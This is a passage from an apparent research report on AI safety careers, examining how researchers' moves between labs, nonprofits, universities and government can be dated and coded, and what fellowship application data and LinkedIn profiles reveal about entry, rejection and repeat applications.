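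Nanda's long account includes more of the alternatives he considered. He had expected to work in finance and nearly accepted a full-time offer from a trading firm. Instead he spent a year on three safety internships. He considers the research from one almost useless and another internship a bit of a mess. A shorter account could easily have listed only a student group, the internships and Anthropic, his next employer, leaving out how close he came to a career in finance.

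Claims about what would have happened otherwise are the least reliable part of any account. Brewer thinks that knowing people at Oxford who cared about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. Kaufman says that without his student group he would probably have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". Both are reasonable guesses, and the grantmaker had asked for this kind of judgement. But neither of them can know what would have happened, and they may give too much credit to a memorable conversation and too little to the many other ways they could have met the same people.

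An interviewer can reduce the effect of hindsight by asking for dates and documents before asking for reasons. Later events don't change what old applications, rejection emails and grant letters say. It also helps to ask what else the person applied for that year and what they would have done if they had been rejected. Kidd's account includes failed applications to FHI and the Center on Long-Term Risk. He would have had no reason to put the second on a CV, but he ranks it among the things that influenced him most because preparing it introduced him to ideas he later used at MATS.

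## Tracing moves, gaps and returns after the first post

Geoffrey Irving led one safety team at OpenAI and another at Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and announced in 2026 that he was leaving to start a nonprofit. A study that recorded only his entry into the field would miss nearly all of this. A funder that trains people for nonprofits needs to know about later moves because those people may spend most of their careers in companies.

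### Dating and coding a move

A move can be dated by the last day in the old job, the first day in the new one, or the day it became public. News reports often give only the date it became public. Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI, announced on 27 January 2025 that he had left after four years, but Nolan (2025) reported that he had left in late 2024. Using the announcement date would therefore put his departure in the wrong year.

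Employers' announcements are good evidence for job titles and start dates, while personal pages are better for the time between jobs. Old copies of staff pages can narrow the dates further. One version of METR's page on William Saunders lists him as a member of technical staff and another as a former member, so he left between the two. Neither version gives a date or his next employer.

Publications can fill in some of the missing career history. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) reconstructed 157,470 careers by putting each person's papers in date order and treating consecutive papers from the same institution as continuous employment. The method would work less well for AI safety. It covered only people with 10 to 200 papers, which would exclude many contributors to safety research, and it discarded papers that followed an unusually long break in publishing, which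 are the ones that would reveal a gap. A paper may also come out months after its author has left the employer named on it.

Another method is to compare employers once a year. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) counted a move only when a professor's employers in consecutive years did not overlap. It ignored second appointments and changes within a university, and it treated people who left academia as censored. This suits professors, most of whom have one main employer, but in AI safety it would miss changes of work within a company, including some entries into the field. Irpan (2024), for example, described leaving robotics after eight years to join the safety team at the same company, Google DeepMind.

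Whether a yearly check of someone's employer shows a gap also depends on the month of the check. According to *Reflections on AISI*, Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI in April 2024. Checks every July would show a direct move from DeepMind to AISI, while checks every January would show DeepMind in 2023 and no employer in 2024.

A better record for AI safety would have one row for each change in a person's main work. Each row should give both employers, the dates of leaving and starting, any post the person kept, the stated reason, and the date the person gave that reason. The two employers would then show the direction of the move: lab to lab, lab to nonprofit, nonprofit to lab, or into or out of a university or government.

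When an organisation changes its name, its staff can appear to have changed employer. The UK institute dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. METR is a harder case because it began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. Someone who worked there throughout changed employer on paper but kept the same job. It would be reasonable to record this as a spin-off and leave it out of any count of moves.

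### Moves between labs and nonprofits

Jan Leike's career provides the clearest example of a move between labs. He joined OpenAI around the start of 2021 to lead its alignment team, and later co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. He joined Anthropic later that month, intending to continue the same work, according to a later Fortune newsletter (2024).

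In the largest move between labs, a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial and paying less attention to safety (Fortune, 2025). In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion thread from the time, outsiders named a dozen people who were leaving but did not know what the new project was. They took some of the departure dates, which ran from December to February, from LinkedIn. Several years later, a commenter noted that about 90% of the people in the thread by then worked at Anthropic. Because these moves were not independent, a count of lab-to-lab moves should mark them as one event.

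Saunders worked on OpenAI's alignment team for three years and resigned on 15 February 2024. He announced this in a forum post under the username William_S, and when a reader asked why he was posting it, he replied, "No comment." That September, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). His reason for leaving would correctly have been recorded as "not stated" in spring 2024, but by autumn there was a detailed public account. He then worked at METR, so his move counts as one from a lab to a nonprofit.

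Beth Barnes made a similar move earlier, working at DeepMind and then OpenAI before founding METR. METR's *Beth Barnes* gives neither dates nor reasons for these moves. Barnes has written that she signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI, though lawyers have since told her that it is probably unenforceable. Former employees who signed such agreements may have kept quiet about why they left because they thought they had to, so their silence is not evidence that they left on good terms.

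Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. By 27 April 2021 he was working full time on ARC (Christiano, 2021, *Announcing the alignment research center*). In a reply on *Do you still think that people interested in alignment research should apply to work at OpenAI?*, he explained that he had stayed at the company so long largely to help get practical alignment work going there, and that the team still existed under Leike. This may suggest that he felt able to leave once the team could continue without him, but he didn't say so.

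People also move from nonprofits to labs. Evan Hubinger worked at OpenAI, then held a three-year research fellowship at MIRI before taking a safety post at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy at the start of 2019 and led a team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left on 31 October 2025 and planned to start at Anthropic in mid-November. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his new job as helping to design Claude's character. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was at Anthropic by February 2025, working on its plans for handling more dangerous models.

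### Moves involving universities and governments

Sam Bowman, a tenured professor at New York University (NYU), went to Anthropic in summer 2022 and kept his university post. According to his NYU page, he is on extended research leave, leads a research group at Anthropic, still advises some research at NYU and takes no new students. The page doesn't give a reason for the move. If a move counts only when someone changes employers completely, Bowman has never moved, although most of his working time has gone to Anthropic.

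In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave much fuller reasons for entering government. He argued that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He thought too few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He was also uncomfortable that safety work inside labs speeds up AI as well as making it safer. Of the many people he asked for advice, all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

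When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he calls that view "a bad take" and argues that independent organisations can do much more than he had realised. But his stated reason for leaving AISI is family. He is moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he will start a nonprofit for alignment research. A coder who read only the passages on independent research might infer a different reason for his departure.

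MATS's *Paul Christiano* lists Christiano as both executive director of ARC, his nonprofit, and a technical adviser at CAISI, in government. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the foundation, and referred to his government job in the past tense. The foundation, however, says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board and is still a government adviser, who will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The foundation made the appointment, so it is the better source on his role at OpenAI. The move should be coded as an additional post, five years after he left OpenAI's staff, with no departure from government.

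Collin Burns's brief path into government is harder to code. He left OpenAI in 2024, and his LinkedIn profile lists him at Anthropic from that December. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*, reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked Fall. MeriTalk relayed a *Washington Post* report that officials had asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Either way, the appointment is evidence that the government tried to recruit from a lab, but weak evidence that Burns completed the move. Neither account includes his explanation.

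| Direction | Documented cases | Strength of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Lab to lab | Leike, Burns, Irving, Anthropic's founders | Well attested, but all left OpenAI |
| Lab to nonprofit | Christiano, Barnes, Saunders | Well attested, but all went from OpenAI to ARC or METR |
| Nonprofit or funder to lab | Hubinger, Carlsmith, Karnofsky | Three cases, all to Anthropic |
| University post to lab | Bowman | One case, on leave |
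| Into a university | Matthew Farrugia Roberts and Tom Bush, both to doctorates | Students only |
| Into government | Irving, Christiano, Burns briefly | Two completed cases |
| Out of government | Irving | One announced case |

"Well attested" here means only that there is good evidence for several such moves, which doesn't show how common they are. Almost everyone in the table became well known in the field, and most worked at OpenAI at some point. Researchers who have moved between two small nonprofits, or from a lab to a professorship, may be just as numerous but attract no coverage.

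### Counting departures from lab safety teams

No public dataset appears to record safety staff's moves from job to job. MATS looks up where its alumni work, but a person's current employer doesn't show how many jobs they held before.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, gave the nearest thing to a count for one lab. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported his estimate that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained by August. That implies about 14 departures, or more if OpenAI hired anyone for this work in the meantime. The article names ten people who had left, and adding Kokotajlo and Saunders brings the total to twelve, so his estimate is plausible. But it is one former employee's memory of one company during an unusually turbulent period. Kokotajlo also said some who stayed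 had moved to other teams to work on similar projects, and it's unclear whether his 16 includes them.

Researchers can leave a lab's safety team and stay in the field. Leike resigned from OpenAI and was leading safety research at Anthropic within weeks. A team can also close without its members leaving the field. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026 and transferred all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader became the company's "chief futurist". Whether any of these transfers ended a person's safety work depends on what that person did next.

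Public departures continued through 2026. In February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on safety researchers who had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes how Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July as the company merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president. In September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that followed. Researchers who leave for better pay or a shorter commute get no such coverage, so news stories will make alarm look like a more common reason for leaving than it is.

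*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes departures from OpenAI as consistently weighted towards safety researchers, who go to Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded staff stay or return. Several of the careers above fit this pattern. But Leike joined OpenAI to lead its alignment work just as Anthropic's founders were leaving, and Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind. These exceptions don't disprove the pattern, but testing it would require knowing how many safety researchers stayed and how many commercial staff left.

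Even with a perfect count of departures, we would need to know the total number of staff to calculate the rate at which people leave. If five people left OpenAI's safety work in a year, that would be 20% of the 25 safety staff McAleese estimates, or 2.5% of the roughly 200 that Olson's estimate implies. A rate of 20% might worry a funder, while 2.5% would be remarkably low for any employer.

Counts of moves among AI researchers in general are not much help either. Keenable, a tool that compiles answers from web coverage, produced two lists of researchers' moves between the same six labs from January 2025 to about the end of August 2026. *21 documented moves between frontier AI labs since 2025* lists 21, while *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* lists 51. Both lists carry a warning that they are incomplete, and the large difference between them suggests that the omissions are substantial.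 According to a proprietary analysis reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining talent while DeepMind struggles to keep it, but the analysis doesn't separate out safety staff.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 AI researchers between 2000 and 2021, which found that moves from universities to industry were becoming more common. Bowman's move fits that trend, but the study doesn't show how many safety researchers have made the same move, and its data end before most current safety researchers entered the field.

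### Gaps between posts

Most public profiles give years without months, which can hide a long gap. Someone whose old job ended in 2023 and whose new one began in 2024 might have had no break, or one of almost two years. Irving's move from DeepMind to AISI would look continuous if only years were given. Readers know only from his own account that he had about four months between the two jobs, which he spent travelling with his family, wandering around London and working on a mathematical project.

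People have ordinary reasons for omitting periods from their profiles. A CV is meant to show an employer what someone has done, and it rarely has a section for a long holiday or a few months with a new baby. Some people also leave their previous job listed as current on LinkedIn until they have a new one to add, which hides the gap.

Contracts can also create gaps. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing clauses that barred some AI researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months. A researcher under such a clause could have a signed offer from another lab but no new job to list on a profile for up to a year.

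Burns has a gap of this kind. Goldman named him among those who had left OpenAI by late August 2024, and according to his LinkedIn profile, he started at Anthropic in December. The public record doesn't indicate whether he spent the time between resting, looking for work, doing research alone or waiting for a start date.

A CV that listed only employers would also show a gap after Saunders left OpenAI, though he was active for at least some of those months. He signed an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns about risk without retaliation. In August 2024 he and Kokotajlo wrote to a California state senator to criticise OpenAI's objections to a proposed AI law, and the following month he gave his Senate testimony.

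A blank period on a profile should never be read as illness, dismissal or failure, because holidays, contract restrictions, caring for relatives and unpaid work look the same. A wrong guess can also harm the person, since a funder or employer may see it and the person may never get a chance to correct it. The safe entry is "not stated". If someone gives a reason such as "family", the entry should contain only that reason, and nobody needs to find out more.

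### Leave, independent work and returns

**Leave** needs its own code, because a person on leave has neither left their old post nor stopped working. Bowman's leave from NYU began in summer 2022. His NYU page gives the end date as a question mark, and NYU Center for Data Science's *Sam Bowman* lists him as on leave until at least spring 2025. Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* describes a "long-term leave" and refers to his active time at NYU, so the end date is best left open. If he did go back, that would be a return to the university but not a re-entry into AI safety, because he never stopped working on it.

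**Independent work between jobs** is hard to find in these records. Nearly a third of the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey were doing independent research, so such periods must be fairly common early in a career. Yet none of the careers above includes a documented period of grant-funded safety research between two jobs. Christiano may not have had a gap between leaving OpenAI in early 2021 and working full time on ARC by late April, since he wrote that he was "now working full-time" on it and may already have started part time. Grant databases can help, as the Long-Term Future Fund's did with Wentworth, but they don't cover people living on savings.

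Re-entry requires evidence of a funded post in AI safety, then a period away from safety work, then another funded post. None of the careers here meets that test. Irving had already agreed to join AISI when he took four months off, so this was a gap between posts. Christiano returned to OpenAI as a director of its foundation, and Hubinger returned to working at a lab, but neither had left the field.

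The lack of examples doesn't show that people rarely come back. Someone who leaves AI safety for a bank or a medical degree disappears from staff pages, and if they return six years later they may look like a newcomer who used to work at a bank. To find such people, a researcher would have to start with an old list, such as every name on several organisations' archived staff pages from 2021, and look up each person every year, keeping those who disappeared on the list. Labs rarely publish their full staff, so for them the list could use the names on safety papers from that year, though that would leave out people whose work stayed internal.

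## People who arrive after a first career, and people who do not get in

Someone who leaves AI safety may still appear on an archived staff page. Someone who applied for two years and never got a post usually appears nowhere. CVs, staff lists and alumni surveys therefore all suffer from survivorship bias. For MATS's summer 2026 round, a record of the people offered places would omit 2,077 of the 2,203 applicants, going by the counts in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

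This matters more if unsuccessful applicants did the same things to get in as successful ones. If 90% of successful entrants had written about AI safety online before anyone hired them, and 90% of unsuccessful applicants had too, interviews with only the successful ones would make writing seem to help people get in, although it had made no difference. Their records would also make entry look quicker than it is, because they leave out many of the longest attempts, which are still going on or ended when the person gave up.

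Training programmes could fill this gap, since they know whom they turned down. But *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes, found that none publishes a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who chose to talk about their attempts.

### Interviews with experienced professionals

In 2026, two people who were trying to move into AI safety at their own expense published a pair of articles about how hard it was. For the earlier article, which dealt with employers, they wrote to about 20 organisations, heard back from 12, interviewed six people (one of them twice) and received one written response. Most participants worked in governance or in training and recruiting people for the field. Four said that operations and management posts were most often filled through personal connections,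 and all but one of the others implied it.

Participants disagreed about how well outsiders do. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks to make the organisation much more efficient. But a reader who had run a safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that people could learn so fast without a lot of individual mentoring.

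The later article draws on 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals and seven with people on the hiring side. The professionals had worked for about 15 years on average, and some for more than 30, in technology, policy, law, government, healthcare and other fields. The interviewers sorted the answers into themes and compared them across interviews, mostly by hand. Thirteen people described the move into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

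Many of these people wanted operations, communications or policy posts rather than research posts. The interviewers had begun by studying operations and management hiring, and most of the jobs the applicants described were in those areas. The applicants' experiences are good evidence of how the wider field treats outsiders, but they don't show how hard it is for an experienced machine-learning engineer to get a research post.

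One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial, more than the applicant would have expected for a higher post in another industry. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer was unfamiliar with their earlier submission. Nine candidates had no clear idea what employers were looking for. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test a candidate's values but in practice tested familiarity with the community, including its events, programmes and vocabulary.

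Employers also found hiring difficult. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Estimates of the time employers spend on each candidate ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so reading all 670 would take between five and a half hours and seven working days. Recruiters also complained that some CVs matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and one had spoken to applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs. Another hiring manager, however, routinely found at least 20 people in a round who looked ready to advance. In one organisation's work trials, candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

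The search was hard on the applicants. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Seven had come to feel that they could not keep up the effort, and five had turned to building their own projects. Three had won a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship. These figures cannot be read as success or drop-out rates, because the interviewers did not separate people who had already made the move from those still trying. The sample also probably leans towards people who have struggled, since those who had changed careers easily had little reason to respond to the earlier article.

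In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes spending six months trying to enter the field while treating paid work as a side project. Marais redesigned an events page for one safety organisation and a whole website for another, both unpaid. Marais also took courses and went to a conference where people confirmed that the field needed such skills. By June, Marais had promising leads but no paid contract.

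Marais had repeatedly heard that newcomers should write in public, and doubted that this was a good use of most people's time. Ben West, who was trying to hire for such jobs, shared the doubt and suggested that applicants show success in the work they want to be hired for. West also worried that putting "senior" in a job title discourages talented young people. Another commenter objected that this hinted at ageism, and recalled a BlueDot session where many of the people asking questions were convinced they had experienced ageism. West replied that he was not reluctant to hire older people and only wanted a word that implied skill without implying years of experience. The exchange shows that some older applicants suspect discrimination, but testing whether they are right would require comparing how employers treat applicants of different ages who do equally well on the same work test.

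### Why employers turn experienced people away

MATS carried out 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical work. It describes the results as a synthesis of impressions, and the governance findings rest on only a few of the interviews. The main finding was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can supervise only a few junior people well, so an organisation with money for new staff may still be unable to take them on. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision.

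A CV is a poor guide to whether someone can work that way. The interviewees said the strongest signal was having worked with the candidate directly, followed by a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant." This helps explain the long selection processes and the reliance on contacts that the applicants described.

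The field turns away applicants with 15 years' experience even though it is short of senior people. MATS's interviewees lacked senior researchers who can choose a research project and notice when it is going wrong, and 15 years in law or operations don't teach that. People whose first career was in machine learning are in a different position. Employers could judge Alex Irpan's work in robotics and Sam Bowman's work as a professor because it was close to the safety work they moved into.

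Outsiders face another obstacle at frontier labs. MATS distinguishes research posts there from posts for building safety measures into products, which require senior software engineering skills. The labs fill many of the product posts with their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. An engineer who wants to do this work may therefore have a better chance after joining the lab in an ordinary engineering job. Engineers who take that route would never appear among the applicants for a safety post.

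MATS stands to benefit from one of its own conclusions, that fellowships are valuable because they let employers watch people work for months. But some of its interviewees thought three-month fellowships were too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could assess several times as many people.

MATS's application data also suggest that contacts matter. Applicants for summer 2026 could name two referees, and MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how often mentors ranked different applicants. Those who were ranked received an offer or a place on the waiting list. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of everyone else. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no classified referee,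 many of whom had probably dropped out or failed before the ranking stage. Without them, the second figure rises to 8.9%. Mentors ranked only 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI, compared with 11.6% of the other applicants who had referees.

So applicants whose referees came from an unrelated industry did much worse, though the reference itself may not have been the reason. Someone with a referee at a safety organisation has usually worked there or with its staff, and may have better research skills as a result. The gap could have arisen because mentors trusted people they knew, or because they picked the applicants with the most relevant experience.

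### Senior vacancies in a young field

Safety organisations also seem to advertise few jobs for junior applicants. On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot, an unsigned project, counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations, using the organisations' own hiring systems. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) reports that 6% of the roles (about four) were open to early-career applicants and 46% (about 32) had explicitly senior titles.

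The classification is crude. According to the project's *Method & limitations* (2026), a role counted as early-career if its title contained a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if the advertisement asked for at most two years' experience. Titles containing "manager", "lead" or "founding" counted as senior. Roughly half of the roles counted as neither, such as a "research engineer" post with no stated minimum. Only 11 of the 69 gave a minimum number of years, with a median of four. The 6% is therefore the share that clearly invited beginners, and some of the unmarked roles may have been open to them too.

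The sample is also narrow. The project's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that 24 of the roles were at Goodfire, an interpretability company, 15 at the Center for AI Safety and 12 at Apollo Research, so three employers account for almost three-quarters of the total. Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI are missing from the sample. AIS Hiring Snapshot found a similar early-career share on Anthropic's job board and took it as a sign of a field-wide pattern, but most of the jobs listed there are not safety work.

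A broader set of advertisements looks less restrictive. In 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), most roles on its job board were for people with either one to four or five to nine years' experience, with fewer for complete beginners and senior people. Part of the difference comes from how the sources define junior roles. 80,000 Hours would class a post asking for three years' experience as junior, but the post would exceed the snapshot's two-year limit. In both sources, few advertisements are aimed at people with no experience.

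Employers also give newcomers some encouragement. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of people running safety organisations, several of whom thought that one to three years of building a relevant skill, plus an introductory course or a fellowship, could be enough for posts outside technical research. Good chiefs of staff and people with policy experience were among the hardest to find. The interviewees with long careers in those areas might find this exasperating, but an employer who wants both long experience and knowledge of AI safety can reject hundreds of applicants and still find nobody suitable.

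Judging by AE Studio's survey, most alignment researchers are nevertheless under 30. Job listings can show more senior posts than junior ones even when most people hired are junior, because posts that take longer to fill stay listed longer. Suppose a group of organisations opens 60 junior posts and 20 senior ones a year, and that a junior post takes one month to fill and a senior post six. On average, 5 junior posts and 10 senior ones would be open at any time.

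| | Junior posts | Senior posts |
|---|---|---|
| Opened each year | 60 | 20 |
| Months to fill | 1 | 6 |
| Open on a typical day | 5 | 10 |

If senior posts stay open longer than junior ones, three-quarters of the people hired could be junior while two-thirds of the vacancies on any given day are senior, to use invented numbers. The shortage of supervisors and the eight-month selection process suggest that some senior posts do take a long time to fill. An organisation that can't find a supervisor will also open fewer junior posts, which further raises the senior share of vacancies.

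Many junior researchers also get in without answering an advertisement, because an employer has seen their work during a fellowship. A senior title doesn't always mean an older person or a research post. A small organisation may give the title "chief of staff" to someone in their twenties. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) examined three years of advertisements from the 80,000 Hours board. It found that 43% of all posts called for research skills, but only 8.6% of leadership posts did. Just over half of the leadership posts called for management skills. The tags cover only the main skills for each post, so some leadership posts may still require a research background, but a large share of senior vacancies could be filled without relieving the shortage of research supervisors.

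### Trying again, and stopping

Of about 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 569 (26%) said on the application form that they had applied in an earlier round. The figure comes from the unsigned analysis of MATS selection data, which contains errors elsewhere, but this figure is less likely to be wrong because it is a simple count of yes-or-no answers.

| | Had applied before | First-time applicants |
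|---|---|---|
| Applicants with usable answers | 567 | 1,633 |
| Ranked by a mentor, all tracks | 86 (15%) | 102 (6%) |
| Reached mentors on the empirical track | 278 | 513 |
| Ranked, of those 278 and 513 | 72 (26%) | 75 (15%) |

People who had applied before were about a quarter of the applicants but 46% of those whom mentors ranked. On the empirical track, they were roughly 1.6 times as likely as first-time applicants to reach the mentors and, once there, about 1.8 times as likely to be ranked. Mentors apparently preferred returning applicants, or at least something more common among them. The analysis that reports these figures nevertheless attributes most of the advantage to the early screening and concludes that mentors then saw little difference between the two groups.

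Returning applicants' higher acceptance rate could come from another year's research, practice at writing applications, or ability they had all along. People who came close the first time have the most reason to try again, so the returning group probably contains many strong applicants who were unlucky before. The form had no question about which round they had applied to or how far they got. These figures therefore don't show that a rejected applicant would raise their chance from 6% to 15% by applying again.

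Most people who apply to MATS don't return for any particular later round. MATS reports 4,812 completed applications across the four previous rounds. Even if all 569 returning applicants came from those rounds, their number would equal only about 12% of that total. The share of people who returned would be somewhat higher, because some had applied more than once. The others may have found jobs, joined different fellowships, waited for a later round or given up, but the application data don't show how many did each.

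One rejection may mean little, as one person's results from a single season show. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records an applicant's attempts to enter seven programmes, which took about 61 hours of work, 22 of them on MATS. MATS turned the applicant down despite a perfect score on its coding test, and MARS, a part-time mentoring programme, rejected them in its second round. But ERA in Cambridge and Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, both offered places. The applicant accepted Astra, withdrew from another programme before the final interview, and was still waiting to hear from CHAI.

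SPAR had also offered this applicant a place, but only after sending a rejection. A misunderstanding about how selection worked came to light only because the two mentors who had interviewed the applicant were surprised by the rejection and got in touch.

Rejection letters seldom help people work out what went wrong. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares letters from more than 20 organisations, collected by someone who had received several. Almost all advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses. A few gave almost no advice. One exception is ML4Good, which runs training camps and has seven versions of its letter, including versions for people who narrowly missed a place and people who are overqualified. A letter that distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless application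 is much more useful than general encouragement, because it helps the applicant decide whether to try again.

Some people decide to stop applying. *Stop applying and get to work* describes a full-time attempt to enter the field that began in March 2025. The writer spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, found this discouraging, and now recommends a complete change of strategy to people who keep being rejected, can motivate themselves and have enough savings. Other people keep applying without success. *On failing to get EA jobs* lists rejections from ERA, CHAI, a University of Chicago fellowship and two research funders, with "None yet!" under acceptances. The applicant had expected strong competition, but not so many first-round rejections.

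Accounts like these can't show how often people fail, because few unsuccessful applicants publish one. Careers advisers could find out, since they meet people before anyone knows the outcome. Successif's *Challenges from career transitions* draws on more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. If Successif contacted all of them two years after their first session, including those who had stopped replying, it could estimate how many had found a job, how many were still looking and how long each had tried.

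## Testing the staged picture against recorded paths

The staged funnel's claim about order is easier to check than its claim about cause, because a profile that lists two programmes with dates shows which came first.

For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Chris Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships. Clay calls these fellowships "late-stage" because a fellow could go straight from them into a job. Most of them concentrate on research, including MATS, ERA and the fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Talos, in policy, and Tarbell, in journalism, put more effort into placing people.

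| Fellowship | Profiles | Another programme before | Another programme after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
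| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Only about one in eight of these profiles lists an earlier programme, whereas most would if most people took the programmes in order. Nearly as many people took another programme afterwards. In all, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other programme, so 13 (2%) must have done one before and one after. Those 13 are the only people in the dataset known to have taken three or more, which suggests that "fellowship hopping" is less common than complaints about it imply.

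Clay concludes that the fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the usual sequence of programmes. This conclusion fits the LinkedIn profiles, but it depends on which programmes Clay counted and how completely people fill in their profiles.

### Which programmes Clay counted

Clay calls all the other programmes fellowships, but the list of the ten most common links between programmes includes ARENA, a bootcamp, and two part-time research programmes, SPAR and AI Safety Camp. It includes no introductory courses, even though BlueDot has taught more than 7,000 people and would have made the list if it had shared just five fellows with MATS. So Clay almost certainly left introductory courses out, and the 12.4% doesn't measure how many fellows began with one.

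The ten links add up to 77 moves. Of these, 34 connect a late-stage fellowship with ARENA, SPAR or AI Safety Camp, which is the kind of step the funnel predicts. The other 43 connect two late-stage fellowships, such as GovAI and ERA (13) or MATS and ERA (6). In this list, moves between programmes at the same supposed level are at least as common as moves between levels. Clay counted links in both directions together, so the 34 could also include some people who moved against the funnel, such as from MATS to SPAR.

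About 20% of ERA fellows did another programme afterwards, compared with 7% of MATS fellows, a gap too large to put down to chance. The smaller gap in the share who had done another programme beforehand could be chance. Clay takes the higher rate of later programmes among ERA fellows as a sign that ERA feeds other fellowships, although it is about as competitive as most of them.

Extensions are another possible reason. About 75% of MATS fellows stay on for one, according to MATS, and some extensions last a year. Someone who spends nine months at MATS counts as having done one fellowship, while someone who spends three months at ERA and three at Pivotal counts as having done two, despite having less training. The second person also had to apply twice.

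The rows also omit some people. Clay found nine direct links between GovAI and IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, yet only four of the 12 people in the IAPS row had done anything else. So at least five people who attended both are missing from that row, probably because Clay listed them only under GovAI. If Clay listed people who attended both ERA and GovAI only under whichever came first, ERA's "after" figure would rise and GovAI's "before" figure would not. The total of 21.5% doesn't have this problem, so I trust it more than the figures for any one fellowship.

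### Missing programmes and unfinished careers

All these percentages are probably too low. Clay could count only the programmes people listed on LinkedIn, and warns that fellows are much less likely to list junior programmes than prestigious ones. Someone with MATS on their profile has little reason to add a part-time course. If half of the 647 had done an earlier programme, about three in four of that half must have left it off their profiles. That seems unlikely for a paid fellowship, but not for a few months of SPAR alongside a degree.

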